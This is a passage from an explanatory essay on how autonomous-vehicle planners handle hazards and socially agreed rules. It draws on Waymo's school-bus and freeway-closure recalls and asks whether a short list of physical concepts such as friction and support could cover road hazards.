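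Police tape is solid, but it weighs a few grams and tears easily, so a planner that considered only the harm of hitting it would drive through it. The tape's meaning depends on an agreement among people, which no measurement of its strength or position can reveal.

In the United States, drivers generally have to wait while a school bus's stop sign is swung out from its side, even if their own lane is clear. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to wait. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions. Waymo had updated the software in every affected car by 17 November. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it was installed.

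Closed freeway lanes have caused similar problems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes an update that improved how the cars recognised freeway construction zones, and Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June 2026. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways over a series of incidents in construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports two further recalls that month. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, again without a collision. The other followed a crash in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer.

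Many of these rules guard against physical dangers that a car would have trouble detecting. Children may step into the road near a stopped school bus, and a closed lane may have a trench or a road worker further along. In San Francisco, the city's public works department said that cones marked off the wet concrete and that workers with flags stood at both ends of the block. A car that recognized the closure would have stayed out without having to identify the concrete.

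### Can a list of concepts be complete?

Liquid, depth, support, strength and friction are already five additions to solidity. A sceptic of explicit models could object that this list has the same problem as a list of object categories, because engineers would add a concept after every embarrassing crash and the next hazard would need one they had not thought of.

The reply is that each concept covers many kinds of thing. Friction applies to ice, spilled oil, wet leaves, loose gravel and mud. Support applies to manholes, trenches, collapsed bridges and the edge of a ferry ramp, none of which needs its own training examples at this stage of the argument. Mechanics also gives a reason to expect the list of concepts to be short, because a car's motion depends on its weight and the forces that other things exert on it. The road supports the tyres by pushing up on them and exerts friction along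 its surface. Solid bodies push on the car when they touch it, and fluids such as water and air press on it. A new kind of force on a car is very unlikely to appear, even though new kinds of object appear all the time.

This reply works better for motion than for harm. A fallen power line is light enough to drive over, but it may be live. Burning fuel on the road doesn't take away the car's support or resist its motion, but it can burn the car. Heat, electricity and poisonous gas would each need its own entry. Physics probably keeps that list manageable too, but nobody has shown where it ends. Laws and customs, by contrast, are open-ended because people can create new ones at any time, and they differ between countries.

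A short list of concepts can also cover many things that a system must detect. Ice and oil are both slippery, but they look different and occur in different conditions, so a system may need separate training to detect each. Learned systems could have an advantage here because whenever a wheel slips, the car can pair a friction measurement with the image its cameras recorded of that patch a second earlier, much as lidar supplies labels for occupancy networks. A large fleet would collect many such examples without human annotators. Floods are harder to learn this way because a fleet that avoids deep water records little data about it.

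Engineers could also require the planner to have positive evidence of sound road under every metre of a path before accepting it, rather than accept any path where it finds no reason to stop. A network could learn what sound road looks like from the billions of metres that cars have already driven over, without a list of hazards. Cars would then stop at a flood, a trench or a bank of smoke, because they could not see the road surface clearly. This would not help with black ice or freshly smoothed concrete, which both look like sound road. Cars would also stop for shallow water, as they did in Austin and on Oak Street, unless they could find out how deep it was.
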